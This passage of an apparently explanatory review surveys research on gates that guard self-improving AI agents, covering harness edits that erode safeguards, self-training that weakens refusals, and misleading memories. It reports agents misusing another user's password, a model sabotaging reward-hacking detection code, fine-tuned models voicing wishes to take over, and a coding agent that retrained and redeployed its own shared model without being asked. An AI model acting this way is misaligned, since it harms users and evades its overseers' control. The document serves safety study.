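N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Take 100 steps, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1. The gate may accept 1% of unsafe changes, so it must set its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. This is 1.33 above the average for safe changes, and 9.2% of them score higher. Over 100 steps, that makes about 9 acceptances.

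| Steps | Ceiling on safe changes accepted | The same ceiling if 2% of proposals are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 254 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | about 1,900 |

The middle column gives Scrivens's result. A thousand steps yield only twice as many acceptances as a hundred, and a million steps yield fewer than ten times as many.

### What the ceiling leaves out

The last column of the table applies the same formula with a base rate, which Scrivens's model does not have. Because δₙ and TPRₙ are conditional probabilities, a budget of 1 limits wrong acceptances to one on average if every proposal is unsafe, while the ceiling counts acceptances if every proposal is safe. No real loop meets both conditions. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe, the gate can accept 5% of unsafe changes and still average only one wrong acceptance. It then accepts about 254 of the 980 safe proposals.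 Growth still slows, but the ceiling at 1,000 steps is 14 times higher.

The result also depends heavily on the separation. With a separation of 3 instead of 1, the formula allows 464 acceptances in 1,000 steps, even by Scrivens's way of counting. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 for small neural networks that control simulated robots. On a further task, steering a robot around obstacles, eighteen classifiers failed the two conditions. One had learned its training examples perfectly but accepted new unsafe changes almost as readily as new safe ones.

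These experiments show how little a gate can learn from the features Scrivens used, the raw weights and 13 summary statistics such as their average and spread. The changes were random noise, and on the obstacle task only about 19% of them left a safe controller safe. Language model agents, by contrast, propose changes for a reason, and a gate can test a changed agent by running it. When Scrivens let two other kinds of gate run the full safety simulation, neither made a wrong acceptance. The simulation takes a lot of compute, but this result shows that the changes themselves did not cause the low separation.

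Wu and colleagues prove a related result: a loop with a finite error budget can accept only finitely many changes. The proof assumes a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from any one test can favour a change, so the result need not hold for a gate that collects more evidence as it goes. For tests with 512 yes-or-no observations, the bound on the number of acceptances contains a factor of 2⁵¹², which is too large to indicate when a real loop would stop accepting changes.

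Scrivens's model also doesn't account for rollback, since a wrong acceptance that the team reverses within a minute uses up as much of the budget as a permanent one. The model only partly describes human review. A person's final yes or no obeys the same bound, but a person can ask for another test before answering, and that may increase the separation. I read the theorem as a practical warning against running a filter that uses little compute unchanged for thousands of rounds.

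### A gate that certifies a region

Scrivens's way out is a gate that accepts only changes close to weights already known to be safe. Suppose a robot controller never comes within a distance m of any obstacle in a fixed list of test scenarios. Suppose also that moving the weights by a distance d can shift the robot's path by at most L × d. Then any weights within a radius

r = m / L

of the original also avoid every obstacle in those scenarios. The gate measures the distance between the old and new weights and accepts if it is below r. It never accepts an unsafe change, and it needs no simulation. When the loop reaches the edge of the region, it verifies the current weights in full and draws a new region around them.

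This gate is also a yes-or-no rule applied to the weights. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the region contains no unsafe changes that could overlap with the safe ones. Nor would it apply to a classifier that used distance from the verified weights as a feature. The advantage therefore comes from knowing such a region. Scrivens acknowledges that the impossibility result may not apply when a system restricts its changes to a verified region in advance.

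The guarantee holds only if the margin m and L are correct. In Scrivens's robot-arm experiments with obstacles, four of five runs had no wrong acceptances, but the fifth had 6 in 400 checks, which correct values would have prevented. Scrivens also lists the lack of analysis of adversarial changes as a limitation.

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by training an add-on with 147,456 adjustable numbers. All 50 random changes sampled inside the region were safe, and the gate accepted about 35% of safe changes overall. With no failures in 50 samples, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%, so the claim of zero wrong acceptances depends on L. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five as a safety margin. The random directions may have missed the worst one, and training does not move the weights in random directions.

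"Safe" in this experiment meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. The standard was lenient, and 92 of 100 changes outside the region also met it. It can detect a model that has stopped producing sensible English, but it could miss one that has learned to help with harmful requests, as in change D, because that model could predict ordinary text as well as before.

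A test on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, came closer to testing values. Scrivens first defined "safe" as passing 10 adversarial prompts. Over 200 training steps, the gate accepted 158 without running the prompts, and the other 42 all passed. When Scrivens used 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, 49 steps went to the full check and 20 of them failed. The finished model also narrowly failed. Whether the same training looked safe therefore depended on which prompts Scrivens used.

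To certify values in this way, a team would need a starting model known to have good values, a number for how far it is from having bad ones, and a limit on how much a given change in the weights can change that number. For a robot avoiding an obstacle, the number can be its distance from the obstacle. Nobody has an equivalent for honesty or for willingness to ask permission, and testing a model on a list of prompts covers only the situations on the list.

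### The two-part gate

A change can also fail by fitting the tests too closely. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that is allowed to keep expanding what it can represent. Their example is a learner that separates two groups of points with a polynomial and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. With a high enough degree, it can fit any finite set of distinct points, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on those points is no evidence that it will classify new ones correctly.

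Wang and colleagues consider the family of all predictors that an agent could become under its own rules for accepting changes. They prove that learning from a finite sample remains reliable for every data distribution if and only if this family's capacity has a fixed upper limit. Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way.

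Their gate has two parts:

- Validation margin: the error on a separate validation set must fall by at least 2ε + τ.
- Capacity cap: the new version must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

Here ε is a limit on the gap between measured and true error that holds, with high probability, for every member of the family at once. The old version's true error could be ε lower than measured and the new version's ε higher, so up to 2ε of the measured gain may not be real. The remaining τ is a real improvement. Because ε covers the whole family, the loop can reuse the same validation set for any number of edits, as long as nobody uses that set to choose the family or the thresholds. In theory, this solves the problem of edits gradually overfitting to the held-out tasks.

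The margin also limits how many edits the gate can accept. If the starting error is 30%, the best achievable error is 10%, and τ is 1 point, the gate can accept at most 20 edits.

In practice the margin may be too demanding. ε is a constant times √(K/n), where K is the capacity and n is the number of validation examples. If the constant is 1, a capacity of 1,000 and 100,000 examples give an ε of about 0.1, so an edit would have to reduce the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. A large neural network has a far higher capacity. Wang and colleagues note that modern networks often generalise much better than such worst-case bounds predict, and that a practical gate would need a computable substitute for capacity.

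The guarantee also assumes that all data come independently from one fixed distribution, which is doubtful for an agent whose changes affect the tasks it receives. And it assumes the agent can't weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues say the gate must be unchangeable, enforced from outside, or protected by a second gate that checks any changes to it. Otherwise an edit like change B, which corrupts the test record, could defeat both parts.

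The two-part gate protects generalisation, meaning that an improvement on the validation set will carry over to new data of the same kind. Deleting the ask-first rule (change C) can pass the gate because its gain is real and deleting a sentence need not increase the agent's capacity. Adding a penalty for unapproved deletions to the error measure would help protect that rule. But the measure is an average, so a large gain on ordinary tasks could still outweigh a rare disaster unless the penalty reflects how much harm the disaster does.

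## Experiments with gates on prompts and tool rules

The theory so far takes a gate's error rates as given. In 2026 several researchers measured them for edits to a harness, where a safeguard is often a single sentence that an edit can delete. *Masked Erosion*, by So and colleagues, reports the most detailed tests, with 411 improvement loops run under ten gate rules, plus three runs of GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser.

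### How one safeguard hides the loss of another

The loops ran in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, the agent has notes with login details. In the trap tasks, the note for the relevant app holds another user's working password, which the agent never needs, and the harm is using it. In OpsSim, the agent clears out stale cache entries, and the harm is deleting one that is still in use.

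Each harness starts with four written safeguards. The AppWorld ones are:

- AUTH: every note carries the name of its owner.
- VERIFY: use a noted password only if it matches the requester's own.
- PROFILE: after logging in, check that the account is the requester's.
- CAUTION: never act on another person's account.

One of the OpsSim safeguards, CONFIRM, tells the agent to ask the owner before deleting anything, just like the rule that change C removes.

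So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 subsets of each set of four. These are some of the AppWorld results with their main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Safeguards left | Trap tasks with password misuse |
|---|---|
| All four | 0% |
| AUTH only | 0% |
| VERIFY only | 0.8% |
| PROFILE and CAUTION | 5.8% |
| CAUTION only | 16.7% |
| PROFILE only | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

They call a harness protected if its harm rate is at most 5%. Its safety margin is the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would push harm above that line. The full harness has a margin of 2: it stays protected after any single deletion, but losing both AUTH and VERIFY brings harm to 5.8%. A harness with only AUTH has a margin of 1. Both show 0% harm in tests, so the tests can't tell them apart. (The 2 is a close call. If the 5.8% had come out just under 5%, the margin would have been 3.)

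A deletion is "masked" if the harness is protected both before and after it. In AppWorld, deletions that left the harness protected caused new harm in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42.2% for other deletions. The gates tested each edit on a batch of 40 tasks, about four of which were traps, so at the 1.6% rate a batch would show new harm in only about 6% of decisions.

In 393 of the 411 loops, the researchers planted the deletions. Each round proposed removing one of the remaining safeguards, usually for eight rounds, and the gate decided. The main gates were:

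| Gate | Accepts the edited harness if |
|---|---|
| Greedy | it solves more of the batch than the current harness |
| Split-half | it is no worse on either half of the batch and better on at least one |
| Paired | its gain passes a significance test at the 5% level, using only tasks where the two harnesses differ |
| Veto | it passes the greedy rule and causes no new harm in the batch's trap tasks |
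| Audit veto | it passes the greedy rule, and 120 extra trap runs show at most 5% harm and no new case |
| Margin-aware | it passes the greedy rule and stays protected with each remaining safeguard removed in turn |
| Read-only | it passes the greedy rule after the loop has restored the old safety text |

### Deletions that pass by chance

In AppWorld the safeguards barely hurt the agent's performance, so chance decided most comparisons. The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, the split-half gate 44% and the paired gate 4%. Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguard left, while all six paired loops stayed protected. The greedy loops' final harnesses did no better on new ordinary tasks, solving 35.8% against 40.0% for the original.

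Other gates from 2026 also guard against gains that are due to chance. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) treats each test as a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on the new version at every task where the two versions' results differ. A win for the new version multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the new version once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the gate can check the stake after every task and stop early.

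Shawn tried this on small Qwen models with a reused set of 40 problems. When one real improvement was available, the greedy rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of those did not help. PACE accepted only the real improvement. When no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied from run to run, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted almost none. PACE does miss some real gains. When Shawn shrank the available improvement to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them on average.

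A higher average can also hide losses, for example when an edit fixes six tasks and breaks five. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts wins w and losses ℓ task by task and requires w > λℓ, where λ is the number of new successes considered worth one broken task. The share of wins among tasks whose outcome changed must also be significantly above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 2 this threshold is two thirds, and an edit with no losses needs eight wins to pass at the 5% level, compared with five when λ = 1. *SAGE* also caps the share of solved tasks that an edit may break.

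In 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the gate reduced the rate at which accepted edits broke solved tasks. Final scores averaged 8.7 points higher than with the usual rule. However, these results cover only losses of ability, so a deleted safeguard counts as a loss only if some task fails without it.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, are less encouraging about stricter gates. They confirm that scores inside a loop are unreliable. If an edit really lowers accuracy by 5 points and the typical measurement error is also 5 points, the edit will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and it then appears to gain 2.6 points on average. In their experiments, the final score of a greedy loop that reused 16 tasks was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on new tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

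Neither of the two stricter rules in Hu and Tang's pre-registered study beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. One set its threshold from a pilot run, and the other chose an edit on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half. The decline that Shawn reported under greedy acceptance appeared in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs but not in their pre-registered ones. A possible reason is that a version chosen partly by luck has an inflated score, which makes it hard to replace, so the greedy rule becomes stricter by itself. Hu and Tang did not isolate this as the cause.

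The case for using these gates to improve agents is therefore mixed. They are easier to justify as a way to preserve safeguards, because each useless edit a gate accepts could remove a safeguard without improving the agent.

### Deletions that really help

A significance test gives no such protection when a safeguard slows the agent down. OpsSim allows only three steps per task, so DeepSeek ran out of steps on most tasks when it followed all the rules. CONFIRM was the only safeguard that was sufficient on its own for DeepSeek and two GPT-6 models, and the paired gate accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete it. Thirteen of these models' 18 paired loops ended unprotected.

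So and colleagues describe both situations with one number,

z = g√n / σ,

where g is the true gain in success from the deletion, n is the batch size and σ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single task. The greedy gate accepts with probability of about Φ(z), and the paired gate with about Φ(z − 1.645), where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a value. When z is near 0, noise decides. Once it is well above 1.645, the paired gate will usually accept the deletion as well.

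Because n is in the numerator, a larger batch makes acceptance more likely for the same gain. If a deletion raises success by 10 points and σ is 0.4 (both invented numbers), the formula implies that the paired gate accepts it 30% of the time with 20 tasks, 47% with 40 and 86% with 120.

To test this, the researchers went back to a four-step version of OpsSim, in which the safeguards cost nothing, and made the owner fail to reply on some tasks. That put a known price on CONFIRM. The table shows how many of six loops ended unprotected:

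| Success lost because of CONFIRM | Greedy, 40 tasks | Paired, 20 tasks | Paired, 40 tasks | Paired, 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | – | 0 | – |
| 3.3% | 4 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 8.3% | 5 | – | 1 | 5 |
| 15.0% | 3 | 0 | 6 | – |
| 31.7% | 5 | – | 4 | – |

At a cost of 15%, every harness stayed protected in the loops with 20-task batches, while all six lost their protection in the loops with 40-task batches. The 120-task results are weaker evidence because those batches drew repeatedly from only 60 ordinary tasks. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances.

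More test tasks help a gate distinguish real gains from luck, but a team that enlarges its test batches should also add a separate check on its safeguards.

### What a stricter gate gives up

So and colleagues also replayed two beneficial edits, one worth 7.5 points of success and one worth 27.5, through the same AppWorld gates:

| Gate | Masked deletions accepted | 7.5-point gain accepted | 27.5-point gain accepted |
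|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, 5% level | 4% | 8% | 91% |
| Paired, 10% level | 7% | 23% | 95% |
| Paired, 20% level | 17% | 54% | 98% |
| Greedy | 63% | 96% | 100% |

At the usual 5% level, the paired gate protects safeguards mostly by rejecting nearly all edits with small effects, including a real 7.5-point gain in 92% of decisions. Loosening the level to 20% recovers many of those gains but also lets through about four times as many masked deletions. The best setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as in the rule p < G/(C + G), and on how often the proposer suggests each kind of edit.

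Even at the strict setting, the paired gate left the AppWorld harness unprotected in 79% of 200-round simulations. A betting test of the kind Shawn uses reduced this to 12%, and dividing a fixed error budget among the rounds reduced it to almost zero. Both methods again missed small gains. The betting test accepted the 7.5-point edit in 2% of decisions, and the budgeted test almost never accepted it. In three-step OpsSim, where deletions raise success, the betting and budgeted tests still left the harness unprotected in 80% and 60% of simulations, respectively. An error budget doesn't prevent this because it limits only mistakes about whether success rose.

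### Harm checks and a change of model

The audit veto tested each new harness for harm, with 120 trap runs, as well as for success. In a version of OpsSim where only one safeguard blocked each trap, it rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy rule would have accepted. In AppWorld, where the safeguards overlap, none of its six loops ended unprotected, but five of the six final harnesses had a margin of only 1.

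*Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant* (Kumar, Talreja and Jha, 2026) proposes a related check called a semantic floor. As So and colleagues describe it, the edited safety gate must still behave like a reference version, not just have its text present. They did not run loops with such a floor, but they projected that if the edited harness always had to remain protected, it would never become exposed under the same model, and its margin would fall to 1 and stay there.

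The lost margin matters if an operator later moves the harness to another model. One loop with the ordinary veto accepted three deletions in a row and kept only VERIFY. With the resulting harness, DeepSeek misused passwords in 2.5% of trap runs, while Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, did so in 57.5%. Qwen3-30B had not misused any with the original harness. Two stronger models misused passwords in at most 5% of runs with the reduced harness.

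Qwen3-30B misused passwords in 2 of 200 runs when the harness kept AUTH and at least one other safeguard, 9 of 40 with AUTH alone, and 89 of 200 without AUTH. The model solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so it might try any password it finds when it gets stuck. Getting stuck is unlikely to fully explain the misuse, though, because the model used up its steps in most runs whichever safeguards remained. VERIFY can replace AUTH for DeepSeek, but not for Qwen3-30B.

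A harness that passes its safety tests has therefore passed them only for the model used in those tests. The experiments assume that the operator does not repeat the tests after switching models, for example to a cheaper one, and nobody has measured how often operators skip this step.

### Loops without planted deletions

Planted deletions test how a gate responds when a safeguard is at stake, but they don't measure how often a real proposer would try to remove one. In 18 further loops, DeepSeek could rewrite the harness freely to make it cheaper to run. It rarely deleted a rule and more often softened one. One rewrite required the agent to check the account after login only if it already doubted who owned the password. When that rule was the only safeguard, the misuse rate was 63% with the softened wording and 38% with the original.

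The researchers tested ten edits to safety text on new tasks after the gates had accepted them. Seven of the edits relaxed a check. Accepted edits raised success by 7.5 points on average, so these edits passed partly because most of them really helped.

GEPA is an optimiser that shows a model the records of some tasks and asks for a better prompt. It keeps a candidate that beats its parent on four tasks, and finally returns the one with the best validation score. In three runs of unmodified GEPA, So and colleagues scored only task success. Validation scores rose by as much as 22 points, but the final harnesses solved 35% to 45% of new tasks, against 40% for the original. Hu and Tang also found that validation scores overstated the gain in their GEPA runs, by up to 26 points with 16 validation tasks.

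All three final harnesses kept the password rules word for word and caused no harm under DeepSeek. But two of them had rewritten the note template so that each note included an instruction to log in with the stored password. Under Qwen3-30B, the agent misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs with one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with 0 of 80 with the original. The cases came from only a few tasks, so they show that such misuse can happen, but not how often.

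A reviewing model would not have helped much here. The one that So and colleagues used flagged 17 of GEPA's rewrites of the password rules as weakening a check. The researchers read those rewrites and found that 13 had made the rule stricter and only 2 had relaxed it. The same model classified every safeguard as intact in the two harnesses that later caused harm.

The experiments also needed a setting where the written rules affected the model's behaviour. In a customer-service benchmark, the researchers removed the instruction to confirm before changing a record, and DeepSeek still asked for confirmation before all 136 changes. An optimiser could delete such a rule without failing any test, and the deletion would matter only with a model that doesn't already follow the rule by default.

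So and colleagues registered 177 predictions in advance, of which 113 held, 49 failed, 9 partly held and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, 7 held. Most of the other results were in the predicted direction, but two gates that check for harm did worse than expected. One of them, the ordinary veto, was predicted to lose no loops in the version of OpsSim without overlapping safeguards, but it lost five of six. So and colleagues attributed the AppWorld results to chance only after a gain from deletions that they had expected to be real failed to replicate. The batch-size results are better supported, since a simulator had predicted them before the loops ran.

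### Two ways to keep the margin

The first remedy freezes the safety text by having the loop restore it before testing each edit. In four free-rewriting loops with this rule, the final harnesses solved 72.5% of new tasks, the most under any gate in such loops, and misuse under Qwen3-30B was 1.9%. In three-step OpsSim, freezing only CONFIRM kept all six loops protected, while the gate removed the burdensome rules around it. Success was 95%, compared with 100% for greedy loops.

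Freezing requires knowing which text to freeze. One of the four harnesses gained a new tip, outside the frozen part, against spending steps on "extra profile/account checks". The harm in the GEPA runs came from the note template, so freezing the password rules would not have prevented it either.

The second remedy is the margin-aware gate, which removes each remaining safeguard in turn and tests whether the rest still prevent the harm. This is similar to mutation testing, in which software engineers deliberately break a program to check whether its tests detect the fault. In AppWorld, none of the six margin-aware loops ended unprotected, and misuse under Qwen3-30B was 4%, compared with 21% after the audit veto and 48% after greedy acceptance.

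It only partly preserved the margin. Four of the six final harnesses had a margin of 1, because the gate ran only 30 trap tasks for each removed safeguard. With so few runs, a harness with a true harm rate of 10% passes 18% of the time. When the researchers ran these tests with Qwen3-30B instead of DeepSeek, the gate accepted no deletions.

Keeping several overlapping safeguards can also reduce how many tasks agents solve. In three-step OpsSim, the margin-aware gate kept every loop protected, but the agents solved only 65% of tasks. The gate checks whether safeguards can substitute for each other, so it can still accept weaker wording. In all three free-rewriting loops, it accepted a weaker version of VERIFY.

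I would freeze the rules a team already knows it needs and use the removal tests to find out which others matter. The two methods miss different things, and an engineer can run the removal tests occasionally instead of every round.

### Edits that are safe only on their own

A loop can also write new safeguards. In *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a model studies an agent's failures and proposes changes to its system prompt, safety rules, safety notes or tool permissions. A validity check first rejects edits that would raise the safety score by exploiting the evaluator or needlessly removing the agent's abilities. The loop then keeps a change only if measured safety rises and measured usefulness does not fall.

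Over 20 rounds on 15 tasks, each with and without five kinds of attack, the average attack success rate fell from 8.6% to 5.5%. The share of tasks the agent still completed under attack rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged these runs, so a blind spot in the model could have affected both. But the harm score also fell, from 19.8% to 9.8%, on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark with a different judge.

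This rule suits a loop that makes only safety edits. It would reject a better file-editing tool (change A), which would not be expected to raise the safety score. It also measures safety under only one model, so it does not directly protect the margin.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether testing the whole harness after each edit is enough to catch edits that interact badly. In their example, one edit adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another saves a bank account to the agent's memory. A rule lets the group use any saved account. Either edit alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the account.

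They ran the agent in four versions: with neither edit, with each edit alone, and with both. A pair counted only if the first three versions were safe and neither edit alone made the agent less useful. The table shows how many of these pairs were unsafe together, and how many still caused harm under two defences:

| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Unsafe together | Still unsafe with SHE | Still unsafe with runtime monitor |
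|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

They also found 18 sets of three edits that were unsafe only when all three were present. The rates differ widely between benchmarks and don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but nobody had designed the edits to cause harm.

SHE tests the whole harness but still missed 12 of the 43 unsafe pairs. A test run reveals a bad combination only if the task uses both parts, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 saved items in each of three components (memory, prompts and tools), there are 9,200 combinations across components, and one more item adds 440.

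The runtime monitor therefore leaves part of the decision until the agent acts. It keeps a map of items that might interact and checks a combination just before an action that uses it. It ran this check on 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 80 to 140 seconds for checking every action. Three of the 43 unsafe pairs still caused harm.

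## Experiments with agents that retrain themselves or store experience

An agent can also change by retraining its model or storing experience. Experience builds up during ordinary work, often without a proposal for a gate to judge. Shao and colleagues tested four ways an agent can change itself: training on its own data, saving memories, making tools, and rearranging its workflow (the sequence of model calls behind each answer). The agents changed themselves to do better at their tasks, and the researchers measured safety separately.

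### Self-training without harmful data

The main self-training system was Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and solves them. Running the code shows whether an answer is right, so the model can learn without outside data. Shao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after this training. One of the tests was HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Every model gave fewer safe answers after training. When they ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested every 10 steps, safety declined gradually, with no single bad step that a gate could catch.

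Safety fell even when the self-generated data contained no openly harmful content, so a filter for harmful text would have had nothing to remove. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow and that further training easily erodes it. Some of the models were base models, which developers normally train for safety only later, so a finished chat model might lose more or less safety. But safety also fell in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a finished chat model, after training on automatically generated planning tasks.

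A third system, SEAgent, operates a computer and practises on tasks of increasing difficulty. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before training, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

As a remedy, the researchers added a short round of safety training after self-training. In one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

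### Memory, tools and workflow

Saved notes made one coding agent less safe without any change to its weights. The agent, SE-Agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, once without the notes and once with them in its prompt. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other 25% of the answers given with the notes were neither refusals nor successes, presumably because the code was incomplete or irrelevant.

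The notes were about fixing ordinary software, so a reviewer looking for dangerous advice might well have approved them. The comparison can't show whether particular strategies caused the drop or whether any long text about getting code to work would have had the same effect. A team would need to know this before trying to remove the harmful notes.

Memory can also lead an agent to repeat actions that earned good ratings in the past, even when they cause harm. In 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the researchers gave agents a history of past actions and the feedback on each. One medical agent, whose history showed good ratings for reassurance, told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. No model acted unsafely without the history. With it, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro took actions that fit the past ratings but harmed the user or the business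 in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real histories mislead agents.

Another simulation ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds while it collected its own history. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. A gate that tests every tenth or twentieth round could miss such a change for a while, and averaging results over many rounds would hide it for longer.

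The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to combine model calls. Over 20 rounds of optimising for coding problems, AFlow replaced a single call with three independent attempts and a step that combined them. The refusal rate for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step selected for detailed answers, so it could choose a working attack over a harmless simulation. Generating several attempts and choosing among them is standard practice, and the new workflow's code contains no reference to safety.

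The researchers also tried simple remedies for memory and workflow. They told the agents to treat memories as references instead of rules, and they added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the combining step.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's memory | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
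| Histories with ratings | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Each remedy was a sentence or two in a prompt, so stronger ones may do better. But telling the changed agent to be careful recovers only about a quarter of the loss, so a team that finds such a loss should restore the earlier version if it can.

The tool experiments had no earlier version of the agent to compare against, so they measure how often agents create risks, not how much safety they lose. In each of 25 cases, an agent did a harmless task, for which it might build a tool, and then a similar task where security mattered. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Testing the tool alone would miss the second kind of failure.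 Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool and having a model check it again whenever an agent reuses it, but they did not test this.

Agents were worse at judging tools from the internet. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular projects, and the best of six models refused to adopt 7.3% of them. Telling that model to assess each project's safety before adopting it raised the refusal rate to 69%. The instruction's value also depends on how often it makes agents refuse clean projects. By the cost rule p < G/(C + G), a gate that misses three in ten malicious tools is acceptable only if such tools are very rare or do little damage.

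### An agent that retrained its own model

All these agents were in systems built to improve them. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), by the AI security company Irregular, shows that an agent can start retraining without such a system. Irregular used the same open-weights model, whose weights anyone can download, in an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language and in a coding agent that maintained the application.

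The application initially scored 0% on test queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training or deploying a model. The agent decided that the shared model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of examples), and deployed the new version. This replaced the model used by the application and by all future instances of the agent.

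Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to the weights and to training tools, and less often when there was a clear place in the application's code to fix the problem. More capable models proposed it even without any hint of training in the task or the code. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

Irregular then demonstrated two side effects. The updated model could memorize sensitive information during training and repeat it later without access to the source. Self-modification also removed a refusal the model had learned. Each change reached every service and agent that used the model. A test of the query translator would have shown a real improvement, as with the invented coding agent's change D.

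Irregular concludes that controls should cover both whether an agent may change the model and how someone evaluates the changed model before use. The first control is easier to enforce because an operator can withhold write access to the deployed weights. This would also stop an agent from bypassing the team's normal checks on training.

### What a filter on training data can miss

If all training data passed through a filter, the filter could search for passwords, malicious code or instructions for violence, which would catch some of the harm in Irregular's first demonstration. Research on narrow training shows why the rest is harder to catch.

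Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including wishes to harm people or take over the world. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen to show the effect, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

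Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models. They trained each model on about 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly worse after insecure code in both runs. Three more were worse in one run.

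A filter with a good code scanner would find much of the insecure code, but it would also have to treat the examples as more than a code-quality problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the kind of harm varies with the data: models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice give directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The result therefore depends partly on the original model, which a filter that reads only the data can't take into account.

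Reward hacking is a more likely source of such data in a research loop. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with rewards on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. When the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other misbehaviour. In 12% of runs of one test, it tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but not in all agent tasks.

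If the invented coding agent's loop accepts a corrupted test record (change B) and later trains on the records of successful jobs, it could also weaken the model's values (change D). Removing cheating from training records is therefore worthwhile for safety as well as for accurate scores, but a filter can remove only the cheating it detects.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some training data can change a model's preferences even when a person reading the data would notice no sign of them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect, called subliminal learning. A teacher model that has a trait generates material unrelated to the trait, such as number sequences, and a student model trained on that material acquires the trait.

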